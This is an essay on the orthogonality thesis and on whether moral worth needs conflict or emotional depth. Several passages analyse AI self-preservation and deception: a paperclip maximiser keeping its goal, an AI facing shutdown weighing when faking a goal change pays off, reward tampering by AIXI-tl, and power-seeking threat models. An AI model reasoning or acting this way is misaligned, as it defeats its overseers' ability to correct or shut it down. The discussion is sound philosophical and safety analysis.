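# Does greater intelligence imply better values, and is moral worth tied to emotional depth?

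## What do intelligence, good values, moral worth and emotional depth mean here?

Many people believe that a more intelligent mind is, or tends to become, morally better. Many also believe that moral worth and emotional depth come from inner conflict and free choice, so a being that never felt temptation, or could not have done wrong, might behave perfectly well and still lack worth. Philosophers have debated both beliefs since antiquity. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the link between intelligence and goodness, largely because of the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

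The argument about intelligence goes back to Socrates. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he holds that virtue is a form of knowledge and that no one does wrong knowingly, so a person who cheats has misjudged what is good. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire or passion. Later that century, Immanuel Kant grounded moral agency in rationality, and his examples of people who do their duty without any inclination to do it still shape the debate about struggle and credit. The psychologists Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, place Socrates and Kant among the thinkers who resist a sharp separation between intelligence and morality. Hume is on the other side, although Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation.

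### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is instrumental intelligence, and it serves whatever goal one has. A route planner has a little of it, since it finds the quickest way to the airport without assessing whether the trip is wise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the example of chess computers, which differ greatly in strength but have the same goal.

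General intelligence is broader than instrumental intelligence. It covers the full range of human-like cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on one's own goals. Müller and Cannon imagine a person whose upbringing has left her with a goal as strange as counting grains of sand. She could think about that goal and give it up. A more familiar example is a brilliant tax lawyer who can find a way to do almost anything a client wants but has never asked what her own money is for. She has great instrumental intelligence but leaves part of her general intelligence unused. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Whether it would have to be good at questioning its goals, as well as reaching them, is disputed.

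An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only as a means to something else. Completing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it, because they only want to avoid the trouble that would follow from not filing. People generally agree that intelligence improves instrumental goals, since a better-informed person picks better means, but they disagree about whether it improves final goals. An agent has good values to the extent that its final goals are morally good, for instance that other people fare well or that it treats them rightly.

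### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A fraudster may understand honesty perfectly. He has to know what his victims regard as a fair deal, predict what would make them suspicious, and have a convincing justification ready. This is moral competence, which means knowing, predicting and explaining what is right and wrong. He lacks moral motivation, which means caring about doing what is right, or about the people and things that make it right. To measure competence, Myers and Everett ask how well someone understands moral norms, foresees good and bad outcomes, and can justify an action. They measure motivation separately, by asking how much someone wants to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

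Some AI researchers use these terms differently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines "moral competence" as the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons, a stricter standard that the fraudster would fail. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, defines moral motivation as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs, so a candid egoist would count as morally motivated.

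The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes an amoralist who could write excellent ethics papers and give sound moral advice while feeling no pull to act on any of it. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, to some degree, to do it. They can accept that people like the amoralist exist, but deny that such people make real moral judgements. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Someone who expects a very intelligent mind to become good by discovering moral facts must assume realism, so that there are facts to discover, and a strong internalism, so that discovering them motivates the mind to act on them. Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021),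 adds a third necessary assumption, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover these facts. Philosophers dispute all three assumptions.

### Three uses of "moral worth"

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) uses an action's moral worth to mean how much praise or blame its agent deserves for it. In her example, two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. The gifts do equal good, but the donors do not deserve equal praise. Even John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by their consequences, wrote that motive has "nothing to do with the morality of the action" but much to do with the worth of the agent.

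Mill's phrase could as easily refer to the goodness of a person's character, which is a different thing. Character is what a person is reliably disposed to do and feel, and one act can mislead about it. A selfish man who once returns a lost wallet out of concern for its owner deserves credit for that act. Some philosophers separate credit from character more sharply. In the Gifford lecture *Moral Worth and Moral Choice*, H. D. Lewis listed natural generosity and fortitude alongside health, athletic skill and a sense of humour. Lewis thought that people are fortunate to have these good qualities, but that the qualities are not part of moral worth proper.

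Writers on animals often use "moral worth" for moral status, the degree to which a being's own interests count morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has this status if people have a moral reason, however slight, to spare it suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It may be wrong to hurt a hen even though she has earned no credit and has little or no moral character. So the remark that a being "has no moral worth" can mean either that it deserves no praise or that destroying it would not wrong it, and these two claims need separate arguments.

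### Depth and intensity

The depth of a feeling is how far it is bound up with a being's central concerns, beliefs and history. Mendonça (2019), in *What a difference depth makes*, contrasts fear for one's life with fear of being overdressed for an occasion. Depth differs from intensity, since a tantrum is intense but can be about something trivial. Arpaly similarly distinguishes how much someone cares from how strongly she feels at a given moment, although surges of emotion are some guide to how much she cares. In Arpaly's example, a thirsty person may feel her desire for a soda much more intensely than her concern for her friends, yet care far more about her friends.

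David Pugmire's *Sound Sentiments* (2005) is one of the few philosophical treatments of emotional depth. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a deep emotion must rest on real belief and be felt strongly. It must also be embedded, in the way that betrayal by one's most trusted friend can undo one's trust in everybody. It must concern something important, which is why a man who claims to have felt it deeply when rain fell on the car he was polishing can only sound ironic. Finally, the world must be as the person thinks it is.

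This last requirement is the doubtful one. It makes Othello's jealousy shallow because Desdemona has done nothing to justify it, even though the jealousy overturns his whole way of thinking and feeling. The reviewer suspects that Pugmire really means to require justification rather than truth. It seems simpler to call Othello's jealousy both deep and mistaken. Otherwise the definition alone would partly settle whether deep feeling goes with being right.

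### Six propositions

The two popular beliefs break up into six propositions. "Moral worth" in them means credit.

1. Intelligence guarantees good values.
2. Intelligence makes good values more likely.
3. Moral worth requires inner conflict.
4. Moral worth requires the freedom to do wrong.
5. Deep feeling requires conflict.
6. Moral status requires feeling, or grows with its depth.

The only logical link among these claims is that if intelligence guaranteed good values, it would also make them more likely, at least if some less intelligent minds lack them. The reverse doesn't hold, just as height makes a basketball career more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Dung distinguishes a superintelligence that is necessarily moral from one that is very likely moral, and notes that the second is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

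Neither claim about intelligence settles who earns credit. Someone could agree with Socrates that wisdom always brings virtue and still give the wise full credit for good deeds that required no effort or sacrifice. But that belief has an odd result when combined with the view that credit requires the freedom to do wrong. If enough intelligence made good values certain, and good values made right action certain, the most intelligent minds could not do wrong and so would earn no credit for anything. The two beliefs are consistent, but few people who hold both seem to want this result.

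A person can also have the freedom to do wrong without inner conflict, or inner conflict without that freedom. Aristotle calls doing right against contrary desires continence, and he contrasts the continent person with the virtuous one, who has no such desires to overcome. The virtuous person earns no credit if credit requires inner conflict, but can earn it if credit requires only the freedom to do wrong. A woman who finds a wallet in an empty street, for example, is able to keep it even if the idea does not appeal to her. Lewis, by contrast, describes a man who stays at his post under danger, with pain and struggle, although it is not in him to slink away. Libertarians about free will hold that a choice is free only if prior causes do not determine it, so on their view he did not freely choose to stay. Compatibilists reject that requirement and can call him free.

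How deeply someone feels is a separate question from how much moral credit they earn. A parent's love for a child may run through everything the parent cares about, with no contrary feeling, but knowing whether love is usually like that would not show who earns credit for what. On moral status, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* separates the question of what property grounds it from the question of whether it comes in degrees. The sixth proposition contains an answer to each, and one can accept either answer alone. For example, one might hold that status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and that all sentient beings count equally. The idea that status grows with depth of feeling fits badly with the ordinary view of infants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people give infants the highest moral status, yet a newborn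 has had no time to acquire the concerns and history that make a feeling deep.

### Why people hold several of them together

There is a reasonable case for the claims about intelligence. Dung grants that, other things being equal, a smarter person should be better at moral reasoning, as at other reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023), goes further. He thinks that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a practical matter can no longer regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. He has also observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is only slight evidence that intelligence makes good values more likely, because great scientists differ from other people in many ways besides intelligence. It is no evidence that intelligence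 guarantees good values, since a single exception would refute that claim, and Dung names Werner Heisenberg as an exception.

Many people infer good values directly from intelligence. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in all. In one, 353 people in Britain read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Experts had supposedly rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high or very low. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Setting aside the other factors in the design, the difference in intelligence accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings of this moral motivation and about 50% of the variation in ratings of moral competence. In a further study,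 participants rated the agent before and after a sudden leap in its intelligence. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose, with a standardised effect of 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the man.

There is some reason to think that greater intelligence helps with understanding right and wrong. There is much less reason to think it leads to caring about them, if intelligence is defined as compatible with any goal. When Myers and Everett asked directly about the effects of a leap in intelligence, participants expected it to make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

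Lewis's lecture clearly shows a different connection between the demands for conflict and for freedom. Lewis starts with blame. A bank clerk who keeps making mistakes may lose his job, but nobody thinks he is wicked, whereas a clerk who fakes the accounts is blamed for it. Lewis argues that this is because people ultimately can't help lacking aptitude but can help committing fraud. To be able to help it in the full sense, the clerk must have been able to act otherwise with everything else in the situation unchanged. An obvious objection is that human conduct is mostly predictable. A lecturer who has agreed to speak on a certain evening, for example, will normally turn up. Lewis replies that open choices arise only where duty conflicts with what a person most wants to do, and that character and preference determine what people do in all other cases.

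Lewis's theory therefore includes conflict as part of its defence of undetermined choice, and a compatibilist does not need it for that purpose. A drawback of the theory is that a terrified man who stays at his post though his whole nature inclines him to run makes a moral choice in Lewis's strict sense, but a man who stays because it is not in his character to leave does not.

The ambiguity of "worth" probably explains some of the rest, since someone who decides that an angel incapable of sin earns no credit can drift into thinking that the angel matters less. Pugmire links emotional depth to character more deliberately. Mendonça quotes the remark that depth of emotion "may reflect excellence of character", and reports Pugmire's conclusion that an emotion cannot be deep unless it is morally adequate. Yet Pugmire does not think that deep feeling needs conflict. *Sound Sentiments* treats ambivalence,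 the nurturing of contrary emotions, as a lack of whole-heartedness. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic finds this the least satisfactory part of the book, and doubts that argument can settle the disagreement between people who prize whole-heartedness and people who distrust it.

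## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Bostrom pictures the orthogonality thesis as a graph with instrumental intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point pairs a level of intelligence with a goal, and Bostrom claims that an agent could exist at nearly every point. A brilliant mind could aim to cure diseases, count grains of sand, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the stock example of a powerful agent with a worthless goal.

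Many people find such a mind hard to believe in. Bostrom thinks this is because the only highly intelligent minds they know are human, and human minds are very similar. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, since evolution would have shaped it too. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

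The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system, such as a thermostat, lacks the memory to hold a complex goal, such as making society fair. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), says that the thesis is literally false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. These exceptions give little reason to hope that intelligence brings good values, because a goal like making paperclips is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

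### Hume and his critics

Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports the orthogonality thesis, because it means a very intelligent mind could discover what is good and still not want to do it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, as when someone hears the cat and fears a burglar, or if it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve their end. He concludes that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without being unreasonable.

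On this theory, learning more corrects people's beliefs and improves their choice of means, but does not change their basic desires. Someone who finds out how farms treat pigs may stop eating pork. A follower of Hume will say that she must already have cared about animals, or about something else the discovery was relevant to.

Some philosophers think Hume was wrong. *Moral Motivation*, an essay based on a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgements, and that these can move people to act without the help of a desire. Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if this view is correct.

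- A moral belief might motivate an agent and still lose. The agent could have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override it, much as an addict's craving can override his sincere belief that he should stop.
- Intelligence might not bring the belief. An agent could be superb at engineering and strategy without ever forming the kind of belief that motivates by itself.
- A system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, but still be very good at steering the world towards some outcome.

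The overriding desire is the easiest of these possibilities to accept, because it is compatible with moral beliefs having some power to motivate. It would be ruled out only if a full grasp of moral truth had to outweigh every other motive. The second possibility requires that an agent can plan well without understanding morality. Bostrom defends this by defining intelligence narrowly, so that even Derek Parfit's imaginary man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and may well be irrational, can count as highly intelligent.

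### One planner, two goals

A small example shows how the same intelligence can serve different goals. Suppose that a company owns a wire factory and a small clinic, and a planning program has to decide how to spend next year's budget. For each plan, the program lists the possible outcomes and estimates their probabilities. It then calculates:

expected score of a plan = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome under that plan × score of the outcome)

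The score can be the number of paperclips made or the number of patients cured. At first the program has three plans to choose from. Overhauling the factory has a 50% chance of producing 40 million paperclips and a 50% chance of producing the usual 10 million, so the expected output is 25 million. Expanding the clinic has an 80% chance of curing 600 patients and a 20% chance of curing the usual 100, so the expected number of cures is 500. Splitting the money between the two reliably produces 18 million paperclips and 300 cures.

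The program then gets better at prediction. It calculates that the overhaul has only a 10% chance of success, and that the larger clinic has only a 20% chance because of a shortage of nurses. It also searches more widely and finds a fourth plan, which is to sell the clinic and buy a proven machine.

| Plan | Paperclips at first (millions) | Paperclips later (millions) | Cures at first | Cures later |
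|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul the factory | 25 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Expand the clinic | 10 | 10 | 500 | 200 |
| Split the money | 18 | 18 | 300 | 300 |
| Sell the clinic | not found | 60 | not found | 0 |

If the program counts paperclips, it switches from overhauling the factory to selling the clinic. If it counts cures, it switches from expanding the clinic to splitting the money, and it ranks selling the clinic last. Better prediction and a wider search changed both choices but not what the program was counting. With better predictions but no plan to sell the clinic, both versions would have split the money, and an observer might have thought they had the same values.

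This works because the score is separate from the rest of the program, so a programmer can replace it. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true of an AI built like this. Human brains and neural networks do not have a goal written down in one place, so he looks for arguments that cover them too.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No reward-seeking agent can do better, up to a finite constant, and the reward can depend on anything measurable. AIXI will pursue paperclips if a paperclip counter supplies the reward, or cures if a hospital's records supply it. No computer could run AIXI, but there are computable approximations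 that accept any reward in the same way.

However, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, points out that the approximation AIXI-tl can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as the reward signal. It could therefore do just as well by tampering with the paperclip counter as by making paperclips. So although AIXI is a good example of extreme intelligence without any interest in morality, it doesn't illustrate well a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake.

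Armstrong then asks whether such agents could exist in the physical world. He imagines a being with AIXI's unlimited resources that tries to design an AI of ordinary size to serve its goal. If it succeeds, an intelligent agent with that goal could exist. This assumes that there is a good design to find, which is close to what a critic denies. Armstrong therefore argues that the critic has to believe that, for some goal, a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient AI with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. The critic also has to believe that the society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts, because a society working for a goal is itself a kind of intelligent system.

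This is hard to believe about paperclips. A critic could make the more modest claim that a society might make paperclips efficiently under threat but would drift back to other goals once the threat had gone. The strange goal would then be possible but unstable.

Armstrong notes that human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If a person can have a goal, people could presumably build an AI of roughly human ability that has it. He extends this to stranger goals by observing that many people would do almost anything at gunpoint, without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could build a similar threat into a single system, with a simple monitor that checks progress towards the chosen goal and punishes the rest of the system when it falls short. The system as a whole would then work for anything the monitor could measure. The threatened part might still want only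 to avoid punishment, but Armstrong thinks that if it were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that produces a superintelligence might also shape its goals. Some people expect convergence, meaning that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a few goals. If they are right, a designer who wanted some other goal would fail to instil it, even after foreseeing the convergence and trying hard to avoid it.

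His argument about oracles is more persuasive. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects one to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI asks how many paperclips each of its options would produce and picks the one that would produce the most, so the pair behaves like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. An oracle with moral goals of its own might refuse to answer, but skill at prediction doesn't seem to require it to refuse.

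Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents that people could build, but he does not claim to have proved it. He falls back on the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's possible final goals.

### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

An agent might start with a bad goal and give it up as it became more intelligent. Bostrom thinks most agents would have an instrumental reason to prevent this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity.

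Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1 billion paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it rewrote itself to care about human welfare, it would cure a million patients but make only 10 million paperclips. It must compare these futures using its current goal, which scores only paperclips, so it declines to change. More intelligence would improve its forecasts of both futures, but the cures would still add nothing to the score. Critics who find this notion of intelligence too narrow would say that a truly intelligent agent could also ask whether paperclips were worth making.

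An agent with good goals has the same reason to protect them. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them after taking it.

Bostrom allows exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals. It might have a goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might drop part of a goal if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. It might also change its goals to gain other agents' trust, or to satisfy or frustrate their preferences about what it wants. People sometimes change their own goals knowingly, as when a couple who do not particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

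*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) turns the exception about trust into a counterexample. In its story, a paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goal, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It later adds the flourishing of humanity and makes its code easier to read, so that people can check the change.

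Such a change can make sense even by the old goal. In the earlier example, the maximiser would make 1 billion paperclips if nobody interfered. If it has only a 5% chance of avoiding shutdown with its old goal, it can expect to make 50 million. Suppose that with the mixed goal it would have a 90% chance of surviving and would then make 400 million. It could then expect to make 360 million, so it should change its goal. The same holds whenever its chance of surviving unchanged is below 36%. But if it had more than a 36% chance of getting away with pretending to change, pretending would be better. This is why Miller and colleagues require that others can at least partly observe the agent's goals.

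They count this as a violation of orthogonality because the agent's intelligence affects which goal it ends up with. They distinguish a strong thesis, that almost any level of intelligence and goal are compatible in any environment, from a weak thesis, that almost any such pair is compatible in some environment. They offer their counterexample only against the strong thesis. They accept that the full thesis applies to an AI so powerful that it need not worry about how others treat it, which is the case that matters most to people who hope a superintelligence will be good.

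Miller and colleagues expect that if many equally matched AIs compete to survive, their goals will become nearly identical. The shared goal would be whichever one best influenced rivals. It might include keeping promises, but it might also include carrying out threats, so this convergence would not necessarily produce good values.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence could lead to good behaviour. An intelligent agent might find that behaving well benefits it, develop lasting benevolent dispositions, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each route is either insufficient or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for it. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox explained the weakness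 of the first route. Behaving well benefits an agent when others can monitor, reward and punish it, and humans may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

### Possible, buildable and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal is logically possible. A stronger claim is that people could in practice build such an agent with whatever goal they chose. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent in the minds people actually build, so you could infer nothing about an AI's values from its intelligence.

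Bostrom and Armstrong make a very good case that it is logically possible for any level of intelligence to go with any goal. The planner and AIXI are designs that accept any goal, and a critic would have to explain why no efficient agent could do the same. The only serious way to resist this conclusion is to define intelligence to include good judgement about goals. Under that definition, a paperclip maximiser would not count as intelligent, but it would be just as capable.

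It is less certain that people could build a superintelligence with any goal they chose. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects human beings. He thinks it is probably easier to build one that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one with humane values. This engineering claim is separate from his thesis, and it looks less secure now that developers train AI models on vast amounts of human writing than it did when people expected programmers to write goals by hand.

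Arbital also separates a weak and a strong form of the thesis, but defines them differently from Miller and colleagues. Its weak form is that, for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. Its strong form is that such an agent need not be inefficient or twisted in any way. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason just as well.

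The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems with realistic computing limits. One possible reason is that trainers might be able to reinforce only goals about what a system senses. In the discussion below the Arbital article, he adds that if the orthogonality thesis were false, human values would be much more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips. If he is right, it would be bad news for the thesis to be false, and disproving it would not be enough to show that intelligence leads to goodness.

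None of these arguments shows that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Someone can arrange a pack of cards in any order, but new packs nearly always come sorted by suit. Similarly, even if every goal were possible, developers might nearly always give their AIs good goals, or some bad ones that are easily learned. Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and says that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

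*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more direct objection, that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to be connected in animals, but a weaker reason to expect the same in AI systems, which do not have to find food or avoid predators. The connection also would not be with good values in particular, since a tiger's intelligence serves its needs too.

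Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses some advocates of AI safety of defending the modest claim that an unfriendly AI is possible, then arguing as if they had shown that one is likely or almost certain. Cooper says misleading language in Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers encourages this. The criticism seems fair, because "orthogonal" easily suggests "uncorrelated", and an argument that something can exist doesn't show how likely it is.

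The best reply is that people have denied the modest claim, so it is still worth making. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* gives the example of Yudkowsky himself, who once ran an organisation for creating artificial general intelligence. He argued then that a superintelligence would work out the meaning of life and achieve it, so building one was the best way to improve the world. That argument fails if a superintelligence could pursue paperclips instead. But as a commenter on the post observes, the thesis also allows an AI to have excellent goals, which someone could take as a reason to go ahead and build one.

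The reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good values, but it leaves open whether intelligence makes good values more likely. The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't imply that AIs will have bad values or cause a catastrophe, and it would still be true if every AI ever built turned out to be kind.

### From strange goals to catastrophe

People who predict catastrophe combine orthogonality with other premises. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan an argument that starts with orthogonality, then adds that AIs would do harmful things in pursuit of many different goals and that they might gain capabilities very quickly. Caplan saw no reason to find Yudkowsky's scenarios of rapid gain plausible. *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, also lists orthogonality as one of three sources of danger.

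The premise about harmful means relies on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Staying in existence, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would benefit from more computers, and it might behave well for as long as cooperation got it more of them. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) combines this idea with orthogonality and concludes only that people should not be extremely confident, before deploying a very capable AI, that it will not seek power.

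Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even this combination is far from enough to predict catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power, and that many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Neither of the first two claims implies the next. For example, more money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

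Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they showed that if you shuffle any set of rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Being shut down closes off nearly all options. Thorstad replies that we can't learn much about how a particular agent will behave by counting shuffled goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those preferences would favour a crime, but it does not follow that he could easily have become a criminal, because goals come from learning and training, which do not pick them at random.

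This is a strong objection to any argument that infers the probability of getting a bad goal from the number of possible bad goals. Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that an AI's moral understanding makes extreme misalignment unlikely. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of moral competence, but a fraudster could have given the same answer. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he already cares about other people, and the orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a more capable AI would care about them.

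## Would a superintelligence discover moral truths and be moved by them?

A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be far better than any human at finding things out, so it should discover whatever moral truths there are. Learning that it ought to be good might then lead it to become good and care about more than paperclips.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four possible sources of weakness in Bostrom's theory of AI goals. As Dung reports the argument, it has four premises:

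1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. It is possible to know these truths (the denial of moral scepticism).
3. A superintelligence would know them.
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it (moral internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would necessarily have some motivation to act morally. Dung's summary could suggest that Häggström believes this, but Häggström called all four criticisms "far from conclusive". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he named the combination of views this conclusion requires the Moral Realism Tall Order and said he was sceptical of it.

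Häggström also needs a stronger internalism than the one Dung states. His argument requires that knowing the moral truth compels an intelligent agent to act on it, whereas Dung's premise is only that it gives the agent some motivation. For example, someone can sincerely believe she should stop flying and feel guilty about flying, yet still book a flight to Thailand.

### What metaethicists believe

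Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism. 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism, while slightly more, 44.80%, favour externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without having any motivation to do it.

Multiplying the first two figures, which gives 27%, is not a sound way to estimate the chance that realism and internalism are both true, partly because the two views are not independent. Dung thinks it is clear that being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist. This makes sense. A judgement that theft is wrong naturally motivates if it is something like disliking theft, but then it doesn't report an independent fact. If it is a belief about an independent fact, like a belief about the moons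 of Saturn, it is easier to imagine someone holding it and not caring. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, the two percentages are compatible with anything from about 7% to 41% of them accepting both views.

Even an exact figure for the overlap would only show how many experts hold both views, not the probability that both are true. The survey also had no question about moral scepticism and did not distinguish the strong internalism in the argument from weaker kinds that would not support it.

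Philosophers in general answered much as the specialists did. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, support was 62% for realism and 41% for internalism among all respondents who answered those questions. On the survey's *Moral Motivation* page, 12% were undecided between internalism and externalism, and another 6% thought the question too unclear to answer. In comparable departments, support for internalism fell from 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020, while externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

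Nobody can rule out the whole combination, so Häggström thinks its possibility should lower our estimate of the risk from superintelligence, though not to zero. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says it would be folly to bet humanity's future on every premise of such an argument being true. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, has some sympathy for the idea that beliefs can motivate by themselves, but thinks it too uncertain to rely on when the risks are so large. This seems right, because people could lose everything by relying on a false theory of motivation, but only some time and money by taking unnecessary precautions.

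### Could a superintelligence find the moral truth?

Häggström uses "moral cognitivism" to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what is right. Philosophers normally use the term for a more modest view, that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. In the survey, 69% favoured cognitivism in this modest sense, but someone can hold that view and still doubt that anyone can find out which moral beliefs are true.

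How easily a superintelligence could find moral truths depends on what they are. About 32% of the philosophers who answered a more detailed question favoured naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world. These might be facts about what makes people and animals flourish, which a superintelligence could study much as it would study medicine. But it is hard to see why knowing them would change its goals. Häggström imagines an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go, and supposes that "wrong" simply means "contrary to the Ten Commandments". The AI could easily work out that killing everyone would break the commandments, but it would have no reason to care, since it wants only to win at Go.

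Another 27% favoured non-naturalism, on which moral facts are not part of the natural world. Such facts, if they exist, more plausibly have authority over everyone, including a machine whose goal is to play Go. It is less clear how anyone would detect them, because no experiment could. A realist who hopes for a good superintelligence needs moral facts that are both discoverable and motivating, but the features that make them more plausibly discoverable seem to make them less plausibly motivating, and vice versa.

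People often compare morality to mathematics, which isn't discovered by experiment either. A superintelligence would know a great deal of mathematics, so perhaps it would also know a great deal about morality. The comparison is fair up to a point, but mathematicians can often expose an error by deriving a contradiction from it, while a false moral view may contain no contradiction. Someone who believes that only her own family matters can work out that view in detail and apply it consistently all her life. If careful reasoning mainly makes beliefs more coherent, then two brilliant minds that start with different moral assumptions could end up with different moralities, both coherent.

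Moral truths might also differ between species. A commenter on the essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* thinks morality is what allows members of a social species to live together, and that humans would have a different morality if they were more like lions or naked mole rats. If so, an AI could know every truth of human morality and correctly conclude that those truths don't apply to it.

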